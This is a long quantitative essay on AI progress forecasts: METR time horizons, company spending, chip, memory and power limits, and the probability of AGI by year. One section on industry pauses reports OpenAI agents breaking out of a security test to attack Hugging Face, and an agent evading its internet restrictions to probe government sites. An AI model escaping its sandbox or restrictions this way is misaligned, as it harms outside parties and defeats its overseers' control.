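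If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8x a year, compared with 3.3x if it doubles every seven months. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the best models to about 7 hours by March 2026, and doubling every four months to about 12 hours. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that METR's own tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that.

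Compute growth does not explain this speed-up. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Electrical power therefore grew about 3x a year, and compute grew about 4x a year if chips do 1.28x as much work per watt each year. These totals include chips that serve customers, so research compute may have grown at a somewhat different rate. For the proportional rule to hold, research compute would have had to grow about 8x a year. More likely, the horizon now gains more from each increase in compute than it did before 2024.

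The rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning since 2024 may have provided a temporary boost. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep scaling it at that rate, according to Epoch AI. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. In its original paper, METR also raised the possibility of a one-time boost, but thought it more likely that training models to act as agents would raise the growth rate.

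The next table updates the forecast for both possibilities. It starts from a 16-hour horizon at the end of March 2026 and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000. In the slowdown columns, growth slows at the start of 2028 by the proportion calculated above, so each doubling takes 19/7 times as long.

| Doubling time until 2028 | Month-long tasks, no slowdown | Month-long tasks, slowdown | Year-long tasks, no slowdown | Year-long tasks, slowdown |
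|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2028 | August 2028 | April 2030 | April 2034 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | May 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

The four-year delay for month-long tasks shrinks to a few months or disappears. Even if the old doubling time returned at once, the progress already made would bring models close to that milestone before compute growth slowed. The slowdown would delay year-long tasks by four years if the old doubling time returned, or by one year if doubling continues every four months.

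These dates are too early if the newest models' true time horizon is below 16 hours, and too late if it is above. They are also for a 50% success rate, and a slowdown would delay 80% success on the same tasks by longer because the 80% horizon is further behind.

### OpenAI's higher spending plans

OpenAI's projected spending has risen several times since the paper appeared. In a September 2025 headline, The Information reported computing costs of $350 billion. By early 2026, the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Nearly $440 billion of this was for training, including $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027.

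InforCapital, a finance site, gives OpenAI's training costs as $121 billion in 2028 and $125 billion in 2029. A press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* projects that they will fall below $100 billion in 2030, though the text prints "million", an obvious slip. These figures are consistent, since subtracting the first four years' costs from the $440 billion total leaves about $97 billion for 2030.

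The table below shows the path that the paper's method gives for these figures. It is based on Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, and on the assumption that the horizon grows as fast as compute, as it roughly did at OpenAI.

| Period | Growth in training spending | Growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | 2.0x | 3.0x | 7.5 months |
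| 2027 to 2028 | 1.9x | 2.8x | 8 months |
| 2028 to 2029 | 1.03x | 1.5x | 19 months |
| 2029 to 2030 | 0.8x | 1.2x | almost 5 years |

Higher spending makes models more capable by 2028, but the slowdown still begins that year and then deepens. The paper's rule for the years after 2030 now implausibly projects that OpenAI will cut its training budget by a fifth every year, forever, because the company plans one cut in the year it expects to become cash-flow positive. If spending stayed level after 2030 instead, compute would grow 1.49x a year and the horizon would double about every 21 months. The long-range forecast therefore depends heavily on small differences in one projected year.

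OpenAI raised its planned spending again in the summer. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports an increase from roughly $600 billion to around $750 billion through 2030, reflecting new agreements with cloud providers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July company presentation put the total at $856 billion. She cautions that this figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from a different definition.

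Both totals also include the cost of serving customers, and the effect of the increase on the forecast depends on when OpenAI spends the money. If research spending were 43% higher in every year, in line with the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion, its growth rate would not change, and the extra compute would add about half a doubling to the horizon. Milestones would arrive almost four months earlier while the horizon doubles every seven months, and about ten months earlier once it doubles every 19 months. If most of the increase came in 2029 and 2030, it would postpone the slowdown instead. METR noted in its original paper that forecasts far into the future are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors.

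None of the reported plans would keep compute growing at its old rate of 3.3x a year. With chips improving 1.49x a year, that would require training spending to grow 2.2x a year, from $32 billion in 2026 to about $750 billion in 2030. Spending in 2030 alone would be not far below the July projection for all five years combined.

Projections also move in both directions. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Bernstein, a research firm, added up the computing contracts OpenAI has disclosed and reached only $614 billion by 2030. Bernstein expects yearly spending on these contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031, and delayed or cancelled data centres could lower the total. But CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from a forecast of about $62 billion at the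 start of the year. With that much more revenue, the company could keep raising its research spending for longer than the early 2026 figures imply.

### How the AI Futures Model treats slower compute

A month after the paper, the AI Futures Project released its own model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which also starts from METR's horizon. The forecasters choose a horizon that they think corresponds to an "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace all the programmers at a company developing AGI. They then simulate how quickly compute, research staff and AI's own contributions to research would produce one.

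In this model, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's, slower compute growth delays AGI, but faster research can make it arrive sooner. Algorithmic progress depends on staff and AI systems as well as experiments, and in most of the group's simulations software provides most of the progress towards AGI. A slowdown in compute therefore need not slow software progress in proportion.

The group compared the new model with its April 2025 model. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff delayed the median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, by about a year. Counting experiment compute as an input to research added about another year. The April model had already allowed for some slowing, so the full delay from slower growth, compared with constant growth, is probably more than a year. That delay is not directly comparable with the four and seven years in the paper.

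In the paper's model, every doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. The AI Futures forecasters think later doublings probably take less, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential can never reach. If they are right, getting from AI that can do month-long tasks to the systems they are forecasting would take fewer years of slow compute growth.

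Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, tested this choice by replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential and keeping his other settings. This delayed the Automated Coder by five years, or by only one year when he used the recent four-month doubling time. Both the shape of the trend and its current speed can therefore change the date as much as the projected slowdown in compute does.

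Kokotajlo suspects that reinforcement learning caused most of the recent speed-up, partly because progress on other benchmarks sped up too. In December 2025, he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. He also worried that METR would largely give up measuring horizons by 2027, because building long tasks and timing people on them costs so much. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the horizon was still growing exponentially or had begun to accelerate.

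## Money, chips and power in 2026 compared with the predicted limits

In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected that in 2026 the largest AI cluster would match a million H100s and the world would invest $500 billion in AI. His cluster projection was nearly exact. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest site in November. Investment was about double his projection, at a little over $1 trillion, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. He gave that figure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, which seems to date from August 2026.

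Many of the figures below come from that conversation. Dylan Patel's firm tracks chip orders and data centre contracts closely, but it sells its research to investors, and he was speaking off the cuff. His numbers are worth checking against others where possible.

### Compute: a taper, so far

Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of AI chips from Nvidia's quarterly revenue and estimated chip prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosures, such as the 7 million chips from its last two generations that it had shipped by October 2025. By this estimate, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It grew roughly 6x in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release.

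Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. In November, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6x over the past year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x because newer chips suit that work better. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model many times, so FLOP counts probably understate how fast useful training capacity has grown.

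The world's stock of AI chips is close to what forecasters expected. *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, AI Futures Project, 2025) projected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. The January 2026 count was more than 15 million, and growth of 2.6x from 15 million would give 39 million.

Dylan Patel expects 30 GW of new AI data centres worldwide in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, about 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. Europe 2031 puts existing capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The table combines these figures, using 95 GW for 2029, on the assumption that no chips are retired and that each year's new chips do 1.28x as much work per watt as the previous year's.

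| Year | Added | Total at year's end | Growth in power | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 60 GW | 2.0x | 2.6x |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 110 GW | 1.8x | 2.3x |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 180 GW | 1.6x | 2.1x |
| 2029 | 95 GW | 275 GW | 1.5x | 2.0x |

The first row agrees with Epoch AI's measured 2.6x, which is somewhat reassuring because estimates of the starting total differ a lot. Epoch AI estimated that the chips it counted in January needed only a little over 10 GW. If the total had been 15 GW, adding 30 GW would have made compute grow 3.8x in 2026, and nobody has measured growth close to that.

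Compute growth slows by about 30% between 2026 and 2029, from 0.41 to 0.29 orders of magnitude a year. At the 2029 rate, compute still roughly doubles every year.

The AI Futures Project has also lowered its forecast of AI compute in 2030. In April 2025 it projected 435 GW by that year, but a draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the group's newer figure as 300 GW. The published version has 373 GW in 2031 after a year of 1.25x growth, which implies a similar 298 GW in 2030. The reduction is only 0.16 orders of magnitude, but at the slow growth rate expected for 2031, it would take another 20 months to reach the old figure.

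### The largest training run

The biggest training runs have used much less power than the total would allow. Dylan Patel says that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos took under 200 megawatts for about two months, and that no single site used more than that for the reinforcement learning. If the chips drew 750 watts per H100-equivalent, which is Dean's figure for chips made in 2025, and ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, pretraining would have used at most 6×10²⁶ FLOP. That is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training, and as the value that Epoch AI's 2024 trend line gives for 2026.

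Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Reaching that from 0.2 GW in 2026 would require power to grow 2.1x to 3.0x a year.

Anthropic had a little under 2 GW at the start of 2026, so the Mythos run used about a tenth of it. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading company uses about half its compute for research experiments, 40% to serve customers and only 10% to develop the model it will release. He thinks companies would struggle to put much more into a single run, because linking clusters at different sites is hard and extra attempts in reinforcement learning do not always help. If they solved those problems, a company could use half its chips for one run and train a model with five times the compute without buying more chips.

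### The leading companies hit their limit sooner

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than the world total. Dylan Patel says each began 2026 with about 2 GW and will end it with more than 5 GW. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

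They have managed this by taking a growing share of what the industry builds. If the two companies together go from 4 GW to 12 GW in 2026 and keep tripling, they would add 24 GW in 2027. That is about half of the world's new capacity, which matches the 40% to 50% that Dylan Patel says they have already contracted. In 2028 they would need another 72 GW, but Patel expects the whole world to add about 70 GW.

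Tripling therefore has to stop in 2028 at the latest. If the two companies take 45% of new capacity in 2027 and half of it from then on, their combined power grows 2.9x in 2027, 2.0x in 2028 and 1.7x in 2029. If they instead take three quarters from 2028, it grows 2.5x in 2028 and 1.8x in 2029. A leading developer's compute growth could therefore slow by about a quarter in a single year, on a log scale, even while growth in the world total slows only gradually. The leading developers' growth matters more for the argument than the world total because they are the most likely to build AGI.

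Dylan Patel nevertheless thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. They earn more from each chip than anyone else and can outbid other users. But the chips' owners may not want to sell. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of these companies are building their own models.

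Outbidding other buyers also costs money. Compute usually rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, has sold some at $25 million to $40 million, and Dylan Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million to get 70% of new capacity. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49x a year, so a doubling in rent cancels 21 months of progress. The forecasts that convert spending into compute at the historical rate, including the one based on OpenAI's budgets, don't include this increase in rent.

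### Money

Dylan Patel expects capital spending on AI of about $2 trillion in 2027 and $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028, including buildings, power plants and chip factories. The total for 2024 to 2029 in his firm's model is about $11 trillion. Subtracting the other years, with Dean's estimates totaling $670 billion for 2024 and 2025, leaves about $3.3 trillion to $4.3 trillion for 2029. Spending would then grow at most 1.4x in 2029, compared with 2x in 2027, and might shrink. This result is rough because the spending categories may not match exactly.

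American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI. That is more than three times the 0.4% that Aschenbrenner gave as the peak for the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. Investment would reach 4% of GDP, the level of Britain's railway boom, after one and a half more doublings, or in late 2027 if it doubles every year.

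The largest technology companies have paid for most of the expansion out of their profits, but that is ending. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. In Dylan Patel's model, $6 trillion of the $11 trillion comes from cash and at least $5 trillion from debt.

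He thinks so much borrowing would raise interest rates for everyone, including other companies and governments, and that politicians would then come under pressure to restrain the builders. Meta recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, and he guesses that it would happily pay 8%. In his view "the world is capital constrained". Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans in August and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two views are compatible because Epoch AI considered a single company with fast-growing revenue over the next year or two, while he considered the whole industry until 2029.

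Whether lenders keep lending depends on revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI companies' revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026, to about $100 billion a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $10 trillion a year by the middle of 2029. The reported revenues are run rates, which multiply a recent month or quarter up to a year, and are not from audited accounts.

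Dylan Patel attributes the growth to rising revenue per megawatt. OpenAI lost money on each query when it served GPT-4 on older chips. Anthropic now earns as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt that costs $10 million to $15 million, and Patel says the company made its first profit in the second quarter of 2026. He expects revenue of $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027.

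His $50 million per megawatt is probably the best case. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 9 GW between them at the end of September if they grew steadily through the year. If nearly all of the $100 billion is theirs, they earn $11 million per megawatt. Only about 40% of their compute serves customers, and they earn about $28 million per megawatt on that part. This is slightly below the $30 million to $40 million that Dylan Patel gives as typical.

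The two companies thus roughly cover the rent on all their compute. They have little left over to pay for the next tripling, so they still rely on investors and on other companies' balance sheets. They could earn more by serving more customers, but Dylan Patel expects them to use a rising share of their compute for research. Dwarkesh Patel asked how shareholders would react. If a company had 20 GW and earned $100 billion a year for each gigawatt serving customers, moving another 10% of its compute to training would cut its annual revenue by $200 billion.

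Until about 2028, money alone looks likely to slow the AI buildout only gradually. After that, the outcome depends on how well AI sells. Adding 100 GW of capacity a year would cost about $5 trillion at current prices, or $7 trillion to $10 trillion once developers also had to pay in advance for the following years' buildings and power plants. That higher range is a quarter to a third of today's US economy. If revenue fell short at that scale of spending, lenders could withdraw within months, which makes money the limit most likely to cause a stall.

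### Chips

In 2025, Todd thought TSMC could make five times as many AI chips by taking capacity from phones. 80,000 Hours now reports that AI chips take about half of TSMC's most advanced output, so taking the rest could only double AI chip production. Dean had expected AI chips to take at most 40% by 2027, even if production doubled every year.

If the AI computing power sold grows 2.5x a year and each chip gets 1.3x better a year, the number of chips grows 1.9x a year. If TSMC's advanced capacity grows 1.2x a year, AI's share of it rises 1.6x a year and goes from about half to 100% in about 18 months, by spring 2028. Phones and ordinary computers would keep some of that capacity, so supply would start to limit AI chips earlier.

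After that, chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC and its rivals equip new factories, and for the most advanced chips that depends on ASML's EUV machines. In an earlier interview reported by Longport, Dylan Patel said ASML makes about 70 a year and might reach 80 within a few years. By the summer he expected it to make 100 a year by 2030. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors inside the machines, had recently raised its plans to match.

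80,000 Hours estimates that a fully stretched ASML might allow only about 20% more chip production a year from 2029. Europe 2031 expects around 700 EUV machines to be in use by 2031. If ASML delivers 100 of them that year, the number in use grows by 17%, and faster machines could account for the rest. The calculation is simple:

1.20 (more chips) × 1.30 (better chips) = 1.56

80,000 Hours rounds this to growth of about 50% a year and estimates that two years of past progress would then take three to five years. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3x a year, it would take 3.2 years, so the upper end assumes that algorithmic progress also slows.

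The 1.56x is the growth in yearly chip production. Growth in the stock of installed chips would slow more gradually, because each year's output would still be large compared with everything built before. If the stock grows 2.1x in 2028 and production grows 1.56x a year from then on, the stock grows 1.8x in 2029, 1.7x in 2030 and 1.6x in 2031. Growth would again taper, but toward about the rate that Todd and Nesov expected after the boom.

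The 20% figure has less independent support than it appears to. 80,000 Hours credits it to Dylan Patel and says it agrees with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and Europe 2031 relies on the same two sources. Estimates of how much EUV capacity AI uses now also differ. Enverus, an energy research firm, estimates that AI took 20% to 25% of the world's EUV layer passes in 2025 and will take about 30% later. A layer pass is one exposure of one layer of a chip. This share can be much lower than the half of TSMC's most advanced output that AI uses, because EUV machines also print memory and less advanced chips.

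Europe 2031 calculates that all EUV machines together could produce enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. Its forecast requires 343 GW of new compute, which would take 39% to 44% of that capacity. If AI gets only the 30% that Enverus expects, the machines could supply at most about 260 GW, and the taper would be steeper.

Memory is the more immediate shortage. Dwarkesh Patel recalled from an earlier interview that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems needs about 61,000 wafers of advanced processors but 170,000 wafers of memory. Dylan Patel says memory makers have been raising prices very quickly and TSMC very slowly, which suggests that memory is scarcer than TSMC's chips. Enverus also treats memory and packaging as near-term bottlenecks and EUV as a later one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity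 to supply it.

High prices should bring more supply. Dwarkesh Patel used an AI model to estimate that about $6 billion of spending on a chip factory adds one gigawatt of AI chips a year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, five years of the factory's output would bring in $1.5 trillion. Even if most of this went to data centres, power and AI companies, the incentive to build factories would be enormous. He asked why nobody was paying ASML's suppliers to expand faster. Dylan Patel answered that the signal moves slowly down the supply chain because each supplier has to be persuaded separately. He did not expect anyone to speed this up before 2029.

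ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also told a conference that demand was clearly outpacing supply (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). On whether ASML would be the bottleneck, he said "there is a bottleneck", because nobody had built capacity at this scale and speed before. He said AI alone had raised the semiconductor industry's growth from around 7% a year to more than 20%.

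Of the physical limits, chips look the most likely to slow growth for years, but the least likely to do so suddenly. Several people agree that the slowdown will come in 2028 or 2029, but most of them got that date from Dylan Patel. Patel thinks China could add to the supply by installing 50 GW in 2029, although much of that would be Chinese chips, which would do only the work of about 20 GW of American ones.

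### Electricity

According to Epoch AI, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Other sites are catching up with Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Abilene site to reach about a million H100-equivalents each by November 2026. It also expected six more sites to have between 1.5 million and 3.7 million by March 2028.

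AI is using a larger share of US electricity than Todd's article suggests. Todd estimates that it will use at least 4% by 2028. 80,000 Hours also cites forecasts of 3.5% to 5%, and one from the research organisation RAND of 117 GW, or 8.4%. Dylan Patel says that 70% of new AI capacity goes to the United States. Applying that share to the total in the first table gives about 126 GW by the end of 2028, slightly above RAND's figure.

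RAND's percentage is also a share of what American power plants could produce if they all ran at once. In 2023 they generated an average of 477 GW, less than two fifths of that maximum. AI data centres with a capacity of 126 GW would use more than a sixth of that average output even at two thirds of full load.

The projections after 2028 are harder to believe. Europe 2031 projects that the United States will host a little under 70% of 373 GW in 2031, or about 255 GW. If the US share of the 30 GW in early 2026 was also 70%, the country would have to add 39 GW a year for six years. During the gas boom of the 2000s, which Epoch AI used as its precedent, American utilities added a net 25 GW of gas capacity a year.

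Some energy forecasters expect far less than this. *Chart of the month* (2026), from the Norwegian risk and energy consultancy DNV, projects that AI will use 3% of the world's electricity in 2040. Data centres drawing 373 GW all year would use about 3,300 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of what the world now generates. World generation would have to more than triple for that to be only 3%. DNV expects growth in AI's power demand to shift from exponential to linear, though still very steep. Linear growth is a taper, because adding the same number of gigawatts each year is a smaller percentage increase each time. If the world added 100 GW a year from 2030, power would grow 1.36x in that year and 1.27x in the next.

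Grid connections were already slow in 2024, and there are signs that equipment is scarce too. Dylan Patel describes people buying gas turbines to resell at a profit to data centre builders. He also lists political obstacles, including a ban on data centres in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. He gives no details, and some of these may be proposals or apply only locally.

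Developers can overcome part of the power constraint by paying more for electricity. It is a small part of the cost of running AI, so 80,000 Hours thinks they could afford two or three times the normal price. Power therefore looks more likely to cause delays than to set a hard limit, at least until about 2028. After that, a 255 GW fleet needs enough power plants to run it, and developers have to order them years before they know whether they can get the chips.

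### Pauses and the calls to slow down

Aschenbrenner, Nesov and Patel predicted that limits on money, chips, power and ideas would slow AI progress. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work over safety concerns. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

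A longer interruption followed in September, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

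Some of the same executives now want the whole industry to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a policy for delaying superintelligence, which Lawfare says Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider necessary. President Trump has promised not to hold AI back, and no government has imposed a general limit.

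The short pauses had little direct effect. At 1.08 OOMs of effective compute a year, two weeks without any progress loses 0.04 OOMs. For the forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over 12 OOMs, that is a third of a percentage point of probability. Most of the companies' chips also kept running other work.

Dylan Patel worries more about an indirect effect, that companies unable to release their best models earn less per megawatt and then cannot outbid others for new capacity. In August he complained that the best model in the world had been trained in February and that the public had access only to a weakened version. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which shows how quickly such restrictions can change. But a long pause that cut revenue just as the technology companies began to depend on debt could cause the financial stall described in early versions of the argument.

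Dwarkesh Patel raised the concern that if governments restrict what companies may sell but not what they may use internally, AI research could speed up inside the companies while the public has far weaker models. Dylan Patel expects governments to restrict internal use as well.

A pause in training also differs from a chip shortage because suppliers keep installing chips, and the company can use them all once it resumes. In a shortage, that compute is never built. Suppose the same forecaster expects no new frontier models in 2028, while compute keeps growing 4x a year and algorithmic research continues at half speed. She gives 2028 no chance of AGI. In 2029, developers can use two years' growth in compute at once, which together with algorithmic progress makes a total gain of 1.92 OOMs, and she gives that year a 16% chance. Without the pause, the two years together would have had 18%. On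 these assumptions, the pause removes only about 2 points and moves the rest of 2028's probability to 2029.

This would no longer hold if investors responded to the pause by cancelling data centres, or if governments agreed to limit the chips themselves. In either case the compute would not be available when training resumed, and the forecast would be much the same as after a stall.

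## The October 2026 restatement and the shape of published forecasts

Benjamin Todd revised his 80,000 Hours article in October 2026, when much of the evidence on money, chips and power was already available. He kept the argument but gave new probabilities for its outcomes. Other forecasters also published probabilities in late 2025 and 2026. Converting all of these to yearly probabilities shows whether the forecasters expect AGI to become less likely to arrive in any given year after about 2030, and by how much.

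### What Todd changed

Todd repeats his March 2025 claims that the decisive period would be around 2028 to 2032 and that progress "won't suddenly halt".

His account of the limits has changed more. In 2025 he listed money first. He now thinks AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars within one to three years on current trends, which could make even another hundredfold increase in training compute affordable, and he calls chip production the bigger problem. He has also dropped signal delay inside large clusters from his list. He thinks even the chip limit might ease if revenue grew enough, since TSMC's capital spending over the past five years was only $150 billion. Chip production is less likely than money to become a limit suddenly, so this change makes a gradual slowdown more plausible.

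Todd now describes three scenarios instead of two. He gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which transformative AI arrives in the next few years. He gives 30% to a medium one, in which it doesn't arrive by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but developers are close enough to build an AI that can replace their programmers in the early 2030s. The last 30% covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI automates many clearly defined tasks but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. He assumes no major pause in any of them, and says his numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

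The fast and medium scenarios, in which the automated programmer arrives before 2036, have a combined probability of 70%. 80,000 Hours says only that the chance of AGI by 2035 seems higher than 50%. The two figures are compatible because, in the medium scenario, AGI might follow the automated programmer within a year or take another three to ten years, which could be after 2035.

In March 2025 Todd gave about 50% to transformative AI by around 2030. The passage of time accounts for the whole drop since then, so the drop doesn't show that he has become more sceptical. If his 50% covered the period to the end of 2030 at a constant hazard rate, the rate was 11.4% a year. A forecaster who had since learned only that the event had not happened would now give 40%. But AI has also progressed faster than Todd expected. In August 2025 he expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026,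 and by September 2026 it had saturated even the hardest tier. That should have raised his estimate, unless new evidence about chips or harder tasks lowered it again.

### How far progress would slow

Todd estimates that repeating two years of past progress would take three to five years if chips run short, and five to seven if growth in research staff slows too. These estimates depend on how fast algorithms keep improving. The table shows the growth in algorithmic efficiency that each duration requires, assuming compute grows 1.5x a year and effective compute used to grow 12x a year.

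| Time to repeat two years of progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.2x | 3.5x |
| 5 years | 2.7x | 1.8x |
| 7 years | 2.0x | 1.4x |

Three years is slightly too optimistic with these inputs, because efficiency would have to improve faster than it does now. Todd may have started from the world's compute stock, which he says grows 3x a year, instead of the largest training runs. Past progress would then be 9x a year, and to repeat two years of that progress in three, efficiency would have to grow 2.9x a year, which is close to the present rate.

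Five years requires algorithmic progress to lose almost half its speed on a log scale, and seven years almost three quarters.

If a forecaster spreads her probability of AGI evenly over orders of magnitude, and two years of progress instead takes five to seven years, her yearly probability falls by 60% to 71%. Todd's scenarios imply a smaller change in the hazard rate.

### The scenarios as yearly figures

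Todd doesn't say exactly when the fast scenario ends. His description of the medium scenario suggests the end of 2029, but "by 2029" could also mean before that year begins, and his summary gives "around 2030". The table starts in October 2026, runs the medium scenario through the end of 2035, and assumes a constant hazard rate within each period.

| Fast scenario ends | Yearly probability before | Yearly probability after | Hazard rate before | Hazard rate after |
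|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 17.8% | 4.3% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| End of 2029 | 12.3% | 5.0% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| End of 2030 | 9.4% | 6.0% | 11.3% | 12.9% |

In the middle row, the yearly probability falls by about 60%, which looks like the drop the argument predicts, but the hazard rate falls by only a quarter. On a log scale, about two thirds of the fall in yearly probability comes from the 40% chance that transformative AI has already arrived by 2030. That part of the fall would happen even if the hazard rate were constant.

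If the fast scenario ends a year later, the hazard rate rises slightly. Todd's three round numbers therefore aren't enough to tell whether the rate rises or falls, although he clearly describes a fall.

Todd's probabilities would be different if he expected the hazard rate to fall steeply. In the earlier example of a stall, the rate dropped from 12.3% to 4.6%. If Todd's rate fell by the same proportion at the end of 2029, to about 5.4%, the medium scenario would get 17% instead of 30%, and the remaining category 43%. Todd thinks arrival in the early 2030s is nearly twice as likely as the "by 2030 or much later" argument would suggest.

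His estimate of slower progress can still be right, because the hazard rate also depends on how likely each OOM is to be enough for AGI. If two years' worth of progress takes five to seven years after 2029, but the hazard rate falls by only a quarter, each OOM gained after 2029 must be roughly two to two and a half times as likely to be enough as each one before. That fits the view that AGI is only a few OOMs away, so a near miss in 2029 would leave little further to go. A gradual slowdown would also help explain the small fall in the hazard rate, because growth in the first years after 2029 would be faster than Todd's five-to-seven-year estimate implies.

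Todd's day-to-day uncertainty matters more than any of this. Suppose he moves 25 points out of the fast scenario and splits them equally between the other two. The hazard rate then more than doubles, from 4.9% a year until the end of 2029 to 10.9% a year from 2030 to 2035. If he moves 25 points the other way, it falls from 27.6% to the same 10.9%. A forecaster who lowers the probability of AGI in the next three years also has to lower it for the 2030s, or the early peak disappears.

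A forecaster could also arrive at Todd's numbers without expecting any slowdown. Suppose she thinks the hazard rate is constant and equally likely to be 25% or 6% a year. She would give 39% to arrival by the end of 2029, 29% to 2030 to 2035, and 32% to later, which is almost exactly Todd's 40, 30 and 30. Her overall hazard rate falls over time because each year without AGI makes the 6% rate more likely. Todd expects a fall because rapid growth in compute and staff will end, but we can't tell his reason from hers by the probabilities alone.

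### The AI Futures Project's long tail

The AI Futures Project publishes percentiles as well as medians, and its model includes slower growth in compute. The group's main milestone is still the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. It uses "AGI" only for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The average hazard rate is 11% a year between the first two dates and 3% between the last two. This right tail is longer than that of a lognormal distribution, the shape Dwarkesh Patel suggested. A lognormal through Lifland's first two points, measured from the start of 2026, would reach 90% in about 2054.

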